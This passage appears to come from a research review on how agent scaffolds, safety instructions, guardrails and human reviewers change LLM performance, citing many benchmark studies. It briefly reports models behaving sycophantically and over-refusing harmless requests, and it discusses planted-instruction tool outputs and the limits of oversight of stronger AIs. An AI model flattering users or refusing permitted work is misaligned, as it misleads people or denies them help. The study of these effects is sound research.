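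Planning first hurt Haiku. On the easier questions, it was about half as accurate with planner-then-executor as with ReAct. This is the opposite of an expertise reversal, because the procedure hurt the weakest model but not the strongest. Haiku probably did worse because it had to write its plan before looking anything up, and no reviewer could send back a bad plan. Small models had a similar problem with step-by-step prompts in 2022, when they followed their own faulty reasoning to wrong answers.

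Another registered prediction was that planner-then-executor would help most on questions that come with documents. It did so in only one of the ten combinations of model and difficulty, and that result disappeared when the faulty runs were left out. Only 16 questions had such documents, so the test was weak.

The structured scaffolds took fewer steps. On the harder questions, the models averaged 22 tool calls with ReAct, about 9 with Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 with planner-then-executor, and on average they also finished sooner with the two structured scaffolds. The tools may explain some of the difference, since one search can replace several browser steps. Fewer steps didn't always mean a lower cost. Gemini with planner-then-executor had the highest score on those questions, 86.0%, and the lowest cost per right answer, $0.23, but Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater was the most expensive combination,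 at $1.20 with the faulty runs included.

All these results come from models with reasoning switched off. The registered plan was to have reasoning on, but its cost proved hard to predict in pilot runs. A model that reasons at length can plan and check its work before it calls a tool, so the structured scaffolds may have restored some of the planning and checking lost by switching reasoning off. The effects could well be smaller with reasoning on.

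### Telling an agent to stop when it is unsure

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared two procedures for an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with reasoning on and the same tools in both cases. The agent was prompted either to keep working until it had finished or to stop and report whenever it met a problem or wasn't sure how to proceed. No human read the reports. A short script replied with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description if necessary, and the agent carried on.

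Rodionov tested this agent on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, in which a player must discover the rules of a visual puzzle by trial and error. Agents score higher for completing more levels and for using fewer actions compared with a human. Rodionov also tested two other agents. One had the stop-and-report prompt and a script that restarted the game after each loss, so the model no longer had to decide when to restart. The other, a specialised agent from earlier work, also sorted its observations by level and attempt and had to keep a written account of how the game worked. The table shows average scores, with the reasoning effort setting after each model's name.

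| Model and effort | Keep working | Stop and report | With scripted restarts | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The stop-and-report prompt raised the average score in every row by 1.4 to 7.3 points, and the gains did not shrink steadily from top to bottom. Scripted restarts added more, although the task description already specified when to restart. The specialised agent received no extra facts about the games, and the general one could have organised its notes in the same way. All three changes therefore gave the model procedures it could have supplied itself, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still benefited from them.

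The specialised agent's lead over the keep-working version fell from 25.6 points in the first row to 8.3 in the last, but the keep-working version also had less left to gain. The specialised agent closed 35% of the keep-working version's gap to a perfect score in the first row and 79% in the last. By Rodionov's measure, its token costs were almost seven times those of the keep-working version in the first row and 1.7 times in the last.

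The prompt also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score in AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths with hidden walls, from 60.4% to 63.3% at extra high effort and from 69.4% to 71.9% at maximum. This is useful evidence because Rodionov had developed the prompt on ARC-AGI-3 and hadn't used maze results to choose it. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.2 points at extra high effort and lost 1.5 at maximum. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so these changes amount to a gain of about two tasks and a loss of one or two. Its tasks also have time limits, which may make pausing to report less worthwhile.

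These are averages over two or three repetitions, and Rodionov doesn't claim statistical significance for individual differences. The better versions on ARC-AGI-3 always used more tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning rather than the procedure. An agent that reaches more levels also has more left to play, so it is hard to compare agents at equal cost.

In a separate test, the agent first solved seven tutorial mazes with the walls visible. With GPT-5.5, this practice lowered the score on the next maze in all four comparisons, by 2.4 to 8.5 points. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it raised the score by about 2 points at extra high effort and had small, mixed effects at maximum effort. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if practice helped only weaker models. However, GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on mazes without tutorials, so it's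 not clear that GPT-5.6 Sol was the better maze solver.

### Scaffolds that strong models write for weaker ones

A procedure can also be so detailed that the model has little left to do. Qian and colleagues tested scaffolds on questions about what people believe and want. Each model that wrote a scaffold had 195 labelled examples and could test its program on them before submitting it. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% on the four tests without a scaffold and 76% with one, over 57 runs. With the best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5, it averaged 91%. The larger GPT-5.4 averaged 62% without a scaffold, so a good scaffold raised the score more than switching to the larger model did.

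A scaffold could help even when its builder was no stronger than the model using it. With scaffolds it wrote for itself, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 71% in one programming environment and 66% in another, both above GPT-5.4 without a scaffold. Better builders still produced better scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.7's scaffolds averaged 71% when written with low reasoning effort and 86% at the highest setting. A builder can work out a method once, check it against labelled examples and reuse it thousands of times, whereas a model without a scaffold has to work one out again for every question.

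Much of this improvement came from answering questions with code and fixed rules instead of GPT-5.4-mini. In the best run, code and rules answered 86% of the questions. In another, they answered practically all of them and scored 88%. Across the runs where the researchers knew the share answered by rule, scaffolds with a larger share tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.72). Requiring the model to reason step by step made almost no difference (76.5% with the requirement, 75.8% without it).

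A scaffold that answers everything by rule will score 88% whichever model it contains. Its gain is 88 minus the model's score without the scaffold, so the gain falls by a point for every point the model improves and becomes negative once the model passes 88%. If the scaffold's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, it repairs 88% of the model's failures and damages 12% of its successes. The scaffold can therefore start to hurt without interfering with the model's thinking, since the model isn't involved in producing the answers.

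The real scaffolds in the experiment used a mix of code and model, and they started to hurt the stronger model, Gemini-3.5-flash. Five builders wrote scaffolds for both Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini. Comparing each builder's average on each test with the bare model's score gives 20 cases per model. Accuracy fell in nine of the 20 cases for Gemini, mostly on tests where it already did well, and in none of the 20 for GPT-5.4-mini. The builders adapted somewhat, leaving more of the questions to Gemini than to GPT-5.4-mini.

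Almost all of Gemini's average gain (96%) came from one test, BigToM, which has two-choice questions about people who did or didn't see something change. Both bare models got about half of them right, no better than guessing, and both reached around 90% with scaffolds. It would be odd for two models of such different ability to do equally badly, so they may have misunderstood what the questions required. If so, the labelled examples gave the builders information that the bare models didn't have, and part of the gain on BigToM came from that information.

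### The gap between coding scaffolds

SWE-bench Verified allows comparisons over a longer period, because developers have entered many combinations of model and scaffold on its public leaderboard. A common baseline is mini-SWE-agent, which does little more than let a model run commands in a terminal. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding scaffolds, reports that its core is about 100 lines long and consists of a loop, one tool, a list of messages and limits on cost and steps. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses leaderboard results to calculate the gains from larger scaffolds over mini-SWE-agent. The first row below gives mini-SWE-agent's score, and the other rows give the gains in points.

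| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent (score) | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| SWE-agent | +9.6 | +4.1 | – |
| OpenHands | +13.6 | +5.5 | – |
| Listed as "Tools" | +10.4 | +7.5 | +5.6 |

All three gains fell as the models improved. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites Pimpale and colleagues, who reported 33% for the still older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with little effort to get the best out of the model and 62% with a lot of effort.

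The gains in the table shrink even as a share of the failures left to fix. OpenHands removed 29% of mini-SWE-agent's failures with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16% with Claude 4 Sonnet, while SWE-agent's share fell from 20% to 12%. The entry listed as "Tools" held up best, with 22%, 21% and 17%. If its name is accurate, this fits the idea that the benefits of access last longer than those of procedure, but a handful of leaderboard entries is weak evidence. The teams that submitted them chose their own settings and may have put more work into some combinations than others.

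Barbaste and colleagues report that mini-SWE-agent scores in the same range as systems about a thousand times its size, so 100 lines of code are now enough for a good result on this benchmark. The scores don't show that the larger systems add nothing, because developers measured their own systems, with different models and on different dates. In the matched comparison above, the larger scaffolds still led by 4 to 7 points with Claude 4 Sonnet.

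Barbaste and colleagues describe a study by Lin and colleagues in which tools also helped more than the system prompt. An automatic process started from a scaffold with only a terminal and kept improving it until it scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers tested the parts separately, the improvement came from the tools, long-term memory and *middleware* (code that runs between the model and its tools). The new system prompt didn't help by itself.

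Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids the problems of the leaderboard. They compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a full commercial-grade scaffold, on 300 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. With OpenCode, Qwen3-Max solved about 6 percentage points more tasks (18 tasks) and the stronger Qwen3.7-Max solved 2.7 points more (8 tasks). Qwen3.7-Max also processed about twice as much text per task with OpenCode as with mini-SWE-agent. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the early R1 only a little and the middle generations more. It made almost no difference for the newest, V4-Pro, which solved 34.3% of tasks with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. The gain may have risen before it fell because weak models cannot use a complicated scaffold.

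### What developers have removed

Competitive programming provides one of the clearest cases of a model overtaking a hand-built procedure. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes o1-ioi, a system that entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with a strategy written by its engineers. It split each problem into subtasks, generated thousands of candidate programs, grouped them by their behaviour on test inputs and chose which to submit. It scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. The later model o3 worked from the plain problem statement, with a much simpler rule for picking submissions, and scored about 396 on the same problems, enough for a gold medal.

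During training, o3 had learned to do some of this checking itself. It would write a slow but simple program and compare its output with that of the fast program it intended to submit. As with o1-preview and Medprompt, o3's higher score doesn't show that the older system's scaffold had become useless, because OpenAI didn't report o3's score with that scaffold added.

Anthropic's SWE-bench scaffold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had three tools: one to run commands, one to edit files and a "planning tool" in which the model could write down its thoughts. When Anthropic tested the Claude 4 models on this coding benchmark in 2025, it dropped the planning tool and kept the other two, according to its announcement of the models. One would expect a planning aid to be dropped before tools for running commands and editing files, but Anthropic published no comparison of Claude 4 with and without the planning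 tool, so the size of any lost benefit is unknown.

Developers increasingly train models in interactive environments, where the models learn to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. A survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, calls this *internalization*. The survey predicts that this will change how work is divided between model and scaffold, not that scaffolds will disappear.

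Commercial scaffolds are still much longer than 100 lines. The systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined contain roughly four million lines of code in total, and Claude Code alone has 43 tools. The researchers argue that the extra code mostly serves purposes other than finishing the task, such as safety, recovery from failures, cost control and extensions. Even if a planning step no longer raised accuracy, a developer could still have good reasons to keep most of the scaffold.

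### Where procedure still helps strong models

On two benchmarks of less familiar programming work, however, Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode didn't consistently help the weaker models but did help the strongest. In ProgramBench, an agent can run an existing program and has to write a new one from scratch that behaves the same way. In GitTaskBench, it has to use a code repository to carry out a practical task. On all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1% to 52.5%. On SWE-bench Pro, the same two models had gained 2.7 and 0.6 points from it.

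To find out which parts were responsible, Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and ran each version on ProgramBench. The table shows only the effects for which they report exact figures for both models.

| Added component | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Helper agents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
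| Automatic shortening of the agent's history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

A to-do list for planning brought only small gains, and helper agents with general roles such as "architecture design" lowered the scores. The useful helpers had specific jobs, which were to study how the original program behaved, compare the new one with it, and review the result before submission. These procedures helped two strong models more than better file tools did. The file tools didn't purely add access, since mini-SWE-agent could already read and edit files through the terminal. Shortening the history reduced access, because it removed details of the original program that the agent needed later.

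Individual runs show how the procedure helped. When Qwen3.7-Max had to recreate jq, a program for processing structured data, with the basic scaffold, it tried the original 133 times but missed its main functions and passed 25% of the tests. With the full scaffold, it made 43 better-chosen trials and passed 68%. For a calendar program, it tried the original only 3 times with the basic scaffold and passed 62% of the tests, compared with 45 times and 75% with the full scaffold. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, but across the tasks the task-specific helpers also made very high and very low numbers of trials less common.

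Task difficulty alone doesn't explain when procedures help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed about two thirds of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, which left plenty of room for improvement, yet OpenCode barely helped. Hu and colleagues point out that fixing a reported bug follows a fairly standard sequence of steps and that developers may have trained their models on this kind of task. A model can have learned these steps and still fail for other reasons, such as misunderstanding the code. Recreating an unknown program is less familiar, and the model may not yet have a reliable method for it.

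This distinction also helps explain the other results. The stop-and-report prompt helped GPT-5.6 Sol in strange games but hardly affected it on practical terminal tasks. Procedure seems to help less once a model has mastered the method for a kind of task, but it can help the same model again on tasks whose method it hasn't mastered. A developer deciding whether to keep a planning loop should therefore look at how the agent works without it, as well as at its score. If the agent already explores sensibly and tests its work, more procedure is unlikely to fix its remaining failures.

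The coding experiments have the same weakness as the GAIA study, because Hu and colleagues also ran their models with reasoning switched off. They designed the useful helper agents specifically for ProgramBench, so a general-purpose scaffold may not do as well. They also cut the limit on each ProgramBench run from 1,000 steps to 300, which may have favoured agents that explore efficiently.

### Very small models

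The minimal scaffold that suits strong models works poorly with very weak ones. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested five scaffolds with models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card, using 18 tasks that require the agent to produce files. On a scale from 0 to 1, the minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, scored between 0.01 and 0.28, largely because the models often couldn't write replies in the format it requires. Mingbird, which Wang and Huang designed for small models, scored between 0.59 and 0.97.

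The most useful part identified was a simple rule that stops the agent from repeating the same tool call. Without it, the smallest model's score fell by 0.41, and the model produced no files for 8 of the 18 tasks. Mingbird's central feature, six checks it runs before accepting that a task is finished, had no measurable effect on the average score at any model size. Small models do need a check of this kind in principle. Across all five scaffolds, 127 of 357 usable runs produced none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally, as if the agent had finished.

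Wang and Huang couldn't determine whether scaffolds matter more or less as these models grow. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds widened from 0.65 with the smallest model to 0.82 with the largest, because mini-SWE-agent stayed near the bottom while the others improved. Mingbird's lead over goose, another scaffold, shrank from 0.51 to 0.25, but with the largest model both had perfect scores on 8 tasks, which limited how far apart they could be. The trend therefore depends on which scaffolds are compared. Repeating a single configuration also changed its average by as much as 0.23.

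Two studies that Wang and Huang describe suggest that the choice of scaffold affects success more for weak models than for strong ones. Zhao and colleagues tested six scaffolds with three lightweight coding models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and one model's success rate varied by up to 44 points depending on the scaffold. Park and colleagues studied Claude Code and Codex, which are built around some of the strongest models available. They found that accuracy depended mostly on the model, while the choice of scaffold changed the cost by a factor of up to 2.6.

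## Safety instructions, automatic checks and human review

Developers add some scaffolds to prevent harm rather than to raise an agent's success rate. They may put a warning about deleting files in the prompt, run a program that checks every action, or require a person's approval. Like other scaffolds, these safeguards improve some results and worsen others, but counting successes and failures is a poor way to judge their value when some failures are far worse than others.

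### Why average accuracy can mislead

In an invented example, a company's agent carries out 10,000 actions a month, and one in 10,000 deletes data that the company can't recover, at a cost of $40,000. The company adds a *guardrail*, a check outside the model that can block an action or send it back before the agent carries it out. The guardrail stops half of these deletions. It also blocks 0.5% of harmless actions, each of which takes $20 of an employee's time to sort out. Each check costs 2 cents to run.

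In an average month, this guardrail prevents half a deletion and blocks 50 harmless actions. It therefore lowers the share of actions handled correctly by about half a percentage point, yet it saves $20,000 and costs only $1,200. The net benefit per action is

*frL* − (1 − *f*)*dc* − *k*

Here *f* is the share of actions that would be disastrous, *r* is the share of disastrous actions that the guardrail stops, and *L* is the loss from each disastrous action. The guardrail also blocks a share *d* of harmless actions, at a cost of *c* each, and every check costs *k*. With these numbers, the guardrail saves more than it costs if more than about one action in 167,000 would be disastrous.

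If the company switches to a better model that deletes data only once in 200,000 actions, the guardrail will save $1,000 a month but still cost $1,200. So a safeguard can also stop being worthwhile as models improve, but only once they are very reliable.

It is hard to know when a model has reached that level. If nothing goes wrong in *N* independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*N* (the upper end of a 95% interval). A month without a deletion would show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which is 50 times the break-even rate. The company would need about 500,000 actions without a deletion to show that it no longer needs the guardrail. Tests with a few hundred tasks can measure how a safeguard affects common mistakes and how many false alarms it causes, but they can't show whether it is still worth keeping to prevent rare disasters.

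### Safety instructions and guardrails for agents

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared safety instructions in the prompt with guardrails, using 580 scenarios from areas such as customer service, email and finance. The agent's tools worked normally in 398 scenarios. In the other 182, a tool returned a problem such as an error message, incomplete data or text with planted instructions. An agent succeeded only if it made the right tool calls and gave an accurate answer.

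The three guardrails used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check each tool call an agent proposed for wrong inputs, skipped steps and needless calls. If a call failed a check, the agent received feedback and could revise its plan up to twice. If it still failed, the guardrail blocked the call and alerted a person.

The guardrails raised the scores of all six models tested, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. The table shows scores for four of these models in LlamaIndex, the agent framework in which the researchers built the guardrails.

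| Model | No safeguard | Gain from safety instructions | Gain from guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.8 | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |

The instructions removed about 15% of failures for DeepSeek, the weakest of the four models, and less than 2% of any other model's. The other three still failed more than a quarter of the time, so a lack of mistakes to fix can't explain the difference. Naik and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned what the instructions contain. DeepSeek also chose the wrong tool more often than the others, and the instructions' advice about using tools may have corrected that directly.

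The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs. A change of 0.3 or 0.4 points is about two scenarios, so the small loss for GPT-5.2 Pro is no evidence that safety instructions harm strong models. The two results for Opus with guardrails differ by more than that. The guardrails fixed 30 of its 151 failures and turned 2 of its 429 successes into failures, a gain of 4.8 points, while the table shows a gain of 5.7. The difference may arise because the table's scores give each of the six areas equal weight.

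Those counts give a repair rate of 19.9% and a damage rate of 0.5%. If the rates stayed the same, the guardrails would help any model that succeeds less than about 98% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 could also help Opus 4.5, a larger model from the same generation. Opus received only an objection and did the revising itself, which avoided the risk that a weak model's draft can lead a strong model to keep a bad answer.

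These guardrails may help less elsewhere, for several reasons. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the scenarios and judged the results, so its checks may have matched the judge's standards unusually well. People agreed with the judge on 56 of 60 sampled cases, which is reassuring but doesn't remove the overlap. The researchers also designed the guardrails around the failures they had seen most often. Seven of the eight authors, including the lead author, work for Vectara, which sells software for building agents and benefits if customers believe that agents need more than a good model. Most of the scenarios tested whether agents could do ordinary work correctly, so the gains don't show how well the guardrails would prevent a serious accident.

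### When a scaffold changes the safety test

A scaffold not intended as a safeguard can also affect how safely a model behaves, or at least how safe it appears. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same questions from four tests, with and without three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A third test, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, measures whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy by measuring how often a model resists agreeing with opinions the user seems to hold.

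The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the original copy could then revise it once. The third, called *map-reduce*, had the model split a question into sub-questions, answer them separately and combine the results.

Averaged over all the tests, 75.9% of the answers were safe without a scaffold. The ReAct loop and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points (95% intervals 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.2 to 1.5), which is within the 2 points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (6.4 to 8.1). Gringras had used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, to build much of the testing software, so he repeated the analysis without that model's results, and the map-reduce loss was 5.6 points.

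Much of that loss happened because the scaffold dropped the answer options. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but only 8 of the 423 sub-question prompts Gringras examined contained anything that looked like an option. The model saw the full question again only when it combined the results.

Gringras then added the options to every sub-question for 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of the smaller loss for Llama 4. People who use this scaffold for multiple-choice questions will still get worse answers, but that is not good evidence that splitting up a question makes a model more prejudiced, because the model may not have known what it was choosing between.

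The average also hides changes that matter to developers. Map-reduce raised the score on the refusal test by 8.4 points. With the scaffold, the share of harmless requests that GPT-5.2 wrongly refused fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but the share of harmful requests that Llama 4 refused also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. The test contains three times as many harmless requests as harmful ones and counts both kinds of mistake equally. A developer who thinks that helping with a harmful request is much worse than refusing a harmless one should look at the two rates separately.

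### Opposite effects on sycophancy

The largest difference between models came from map-reduce on the sycophancy test. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's apparent opinion. Gemini is missing because its sycophancy answers came from the wrong version of the model.

| Model | No scaffold | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
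| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

The scaffold helped Llama, which had the lowest starting score, and hurt Opus, which had the highest. Those two results alone look like a clear expertise reversal, but GPT-5.2 started only 6.5 points below Opus and did slightly better with the scaffold. The models also come from five companies that train them differently. Gringras did not measure their general capability, and a model that resists flattery isn't necessarily better at other tasks.

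Four of the five models scored between 29.8% and 33.4% with the scaffold, whatever their starting scores. If map-reduce moves most models towards a similar score, those that start above it will lose points and those that start below it will gain them, whether or not capability plays a role. Llama 4 could not have lost more than 11 points in any case.

Gringras also looked for an explanation in the sub-questions the models wrote. About half of Opus's mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama's. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 18.7% of cases when its sub-questions contained such details and in 46.0% when they did not. More sophisticated models might split up a question more thoroughly and so carry over more of these details, an idea Gringras describes as untested. But DeepSeek included them even more often than Opus and lost only 4.2 points.

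### Strict reviews and false alarms

A safety review can do harm by making a model too cautious. Half of the BBQ questions can be answered from the passage; for the other half, the right response is to say that they can't. In the main experiment, the critic raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 96.8% to 98.6% but lowered it on the answerable ones from 84.9% to 67.9%. Models told to look for bias became less likely to name anyone, even when the passage made the answer plain.

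Gringras tested this further by keeping the number of calls the same and varying how strict the review instructions were. The review was about bias on BBQ and misconceptions on TruthfulQA. The table shows accuracy without a review on 300 questions from each test, and the change in percentage points with the strictest review.

| Model | BBQ, no review | Change | TruthfulQA, no review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
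| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.3% | −2.3 | 98.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | −4.0 | 92.7% | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | −13.0 | 90.7% | +3.0 |
| Llama 4 | 92.0% | −4.3 | 69.0% | +18.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3% | −12.3 | 79.7% | +12.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7% | −22.0 | 83.7% | +6.3 |

The mildest review changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model, so the harm came from the strict wording, not the extra calls. With the strictest review, the models answered "unknown" to 31.6% of the answerable questions, up from 9.4%.

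On TruthfulQA, models that were more accurate without a review mostly gained less from one. This is fading, and the simplest explanation is that they had fewer mistakes to fix. Opus had only five. On BBQ, the review hurt the most accurate model least and the least accurate model most, which is the opposite of an expertise reversal. Opus lost only 7 questions out of 300, which could be chance, but Mistral lost 66. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the losses, since GPT-5.2 lost three times as many points as Llama 4 from almost the same starting score.

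These results also count against the idea that stronger models are generally more vulnerable because they apply rules too literally. Opus mostly didn't over-apply the strict bias review, though a model that follows instructions too literally might have done so.

### Responsibility for safety in a team

Dividing a task among agents creates coordination problems, and one of them may be that no agent looks after the safety of the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

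In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, because the test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents knew about both goals and had to decide how to weigh lives against money. Their safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

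Teams built less safe programs than single agents did. The researchers then tried various changes to the team. In some versions, the manager wrote a *safety document* setting out the requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work. In others, the manager made one programmer the *safety lead*, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. The table shows how many points higher each alternative scored than the ordinary team, with the most capable models towards the top.

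| Model | Single agent | Team with safety document | Team with safety lead | Team with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +53.5 | +78.9 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.8 | +23.1 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | +7.3 | +37.6 | +36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +5.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +10.5 | −0.6 | +10.9 |

Using both safeguards was the most reliable. Mutual critique did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other programmers or the manager, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Making every programmer responsible for safety wasn't reliable either. A group chat helped with only some models.

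Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the agents' records and found that teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the single agent's advantage and 76% of the gain from a safety lead, but only 6% of the gain from the safety document. The document therefore probably worked by making the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not control them, so this analysis can't prove what caused the gap.

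The two tasks together show no trend between a model's capability and its need for these safeguards. In the table, stronger models appear to need them more. But in a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. The document and lead together brought teams to within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The results also show that a developer can't use tests of a single agent to predict how carefully a team will behave.

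A higher safety score isn't always better in the sepsis task, because a program could catch every case by treating everyone, at $4,000 per patient. With both safeguards, the Mythos Preview team caught about 25 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the single agent, presumably at a higher cost. To allow for this, Srinivasan and colleagues also tested single agents whose prompts included two sentences about their responsibility for safety. Teams with both safeguards scored near the top of the range between the ordinary single agents and these more cautious ones. The same safeguards also worked best in the worst tenth of runs, which matter more than the average when the concern is rare failures.

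The study covers only Claude models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The safeguards mostly restored what was lost by dividing the work, so a developer may not need them if one agent can do the whole job.

### People reviewing systems that outperform them

Many organisations require a person to approve what an AI system produces. The reviewer is then the scaffold, and the AI alone is the bare model. As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers that they could wrongly overrule.

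*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

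In two of the tasks Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and working with the AI they scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. When the task was identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, and working with the AI they reached 90%, which was better than either alone. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI and when to overrule it. If so, a reviewer whose skill stays the same can go from helping to hurting when the AI improves.

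The same researchers have since automated this analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found and read the studies, and the October 2026 results cover 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35), so newer AI has not removed the problem. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

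The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. This is only a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways, but it fits the earlier finding that teams of agents gained most on tasks that were easy to divide.

Most of these experiments measure average performance. Like the company's guardrail, a reviewer who lowers the average could still be worth having if they catch the serious mistakes. The analyses don't test this, and people may not be best at catching the worst mistakes.

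### How much a weaker reviewer can add

A reviewer who does worse than the AI overall may still be right about some questions the AI gets wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how often this happens. They collected answers from over 420 people to questions about facts, long documents, difficult reasoning and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, and a majority vote of the people was correct on 49.9%.

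The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The reverse must have been true of about 28%, so always letting people overrule the AI would have lowered accuracy. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe could have answered about 78% correctly. Xu and colleagues chose between the two according to how confident each was and reached 69.3%, 0.4 points better than the AI alone. The AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to ask a person.

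Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used tasks closer to real oversight, such as judging whether an agent's plan is safe or whether a model is being deceptive. They chose tasks that were hard for AI, so people and AI were more evenly matched. Groups of three people voted on each of 3,957 items and were right on 62.5%, compared with 65.3% for a Claude Sonnet model. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%.

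If the people's answers replaced Sonnet's, the repair rate would be 37% and the damage rate 24%. At those rates, the reviewers would improve an AI that is right less than about 61% of the time and make a more accurate one worse. Choosing the right source each time would raise accuracy to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and reviewers. Even when they picked the best rule for each after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

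### Helping reviewers without steering them

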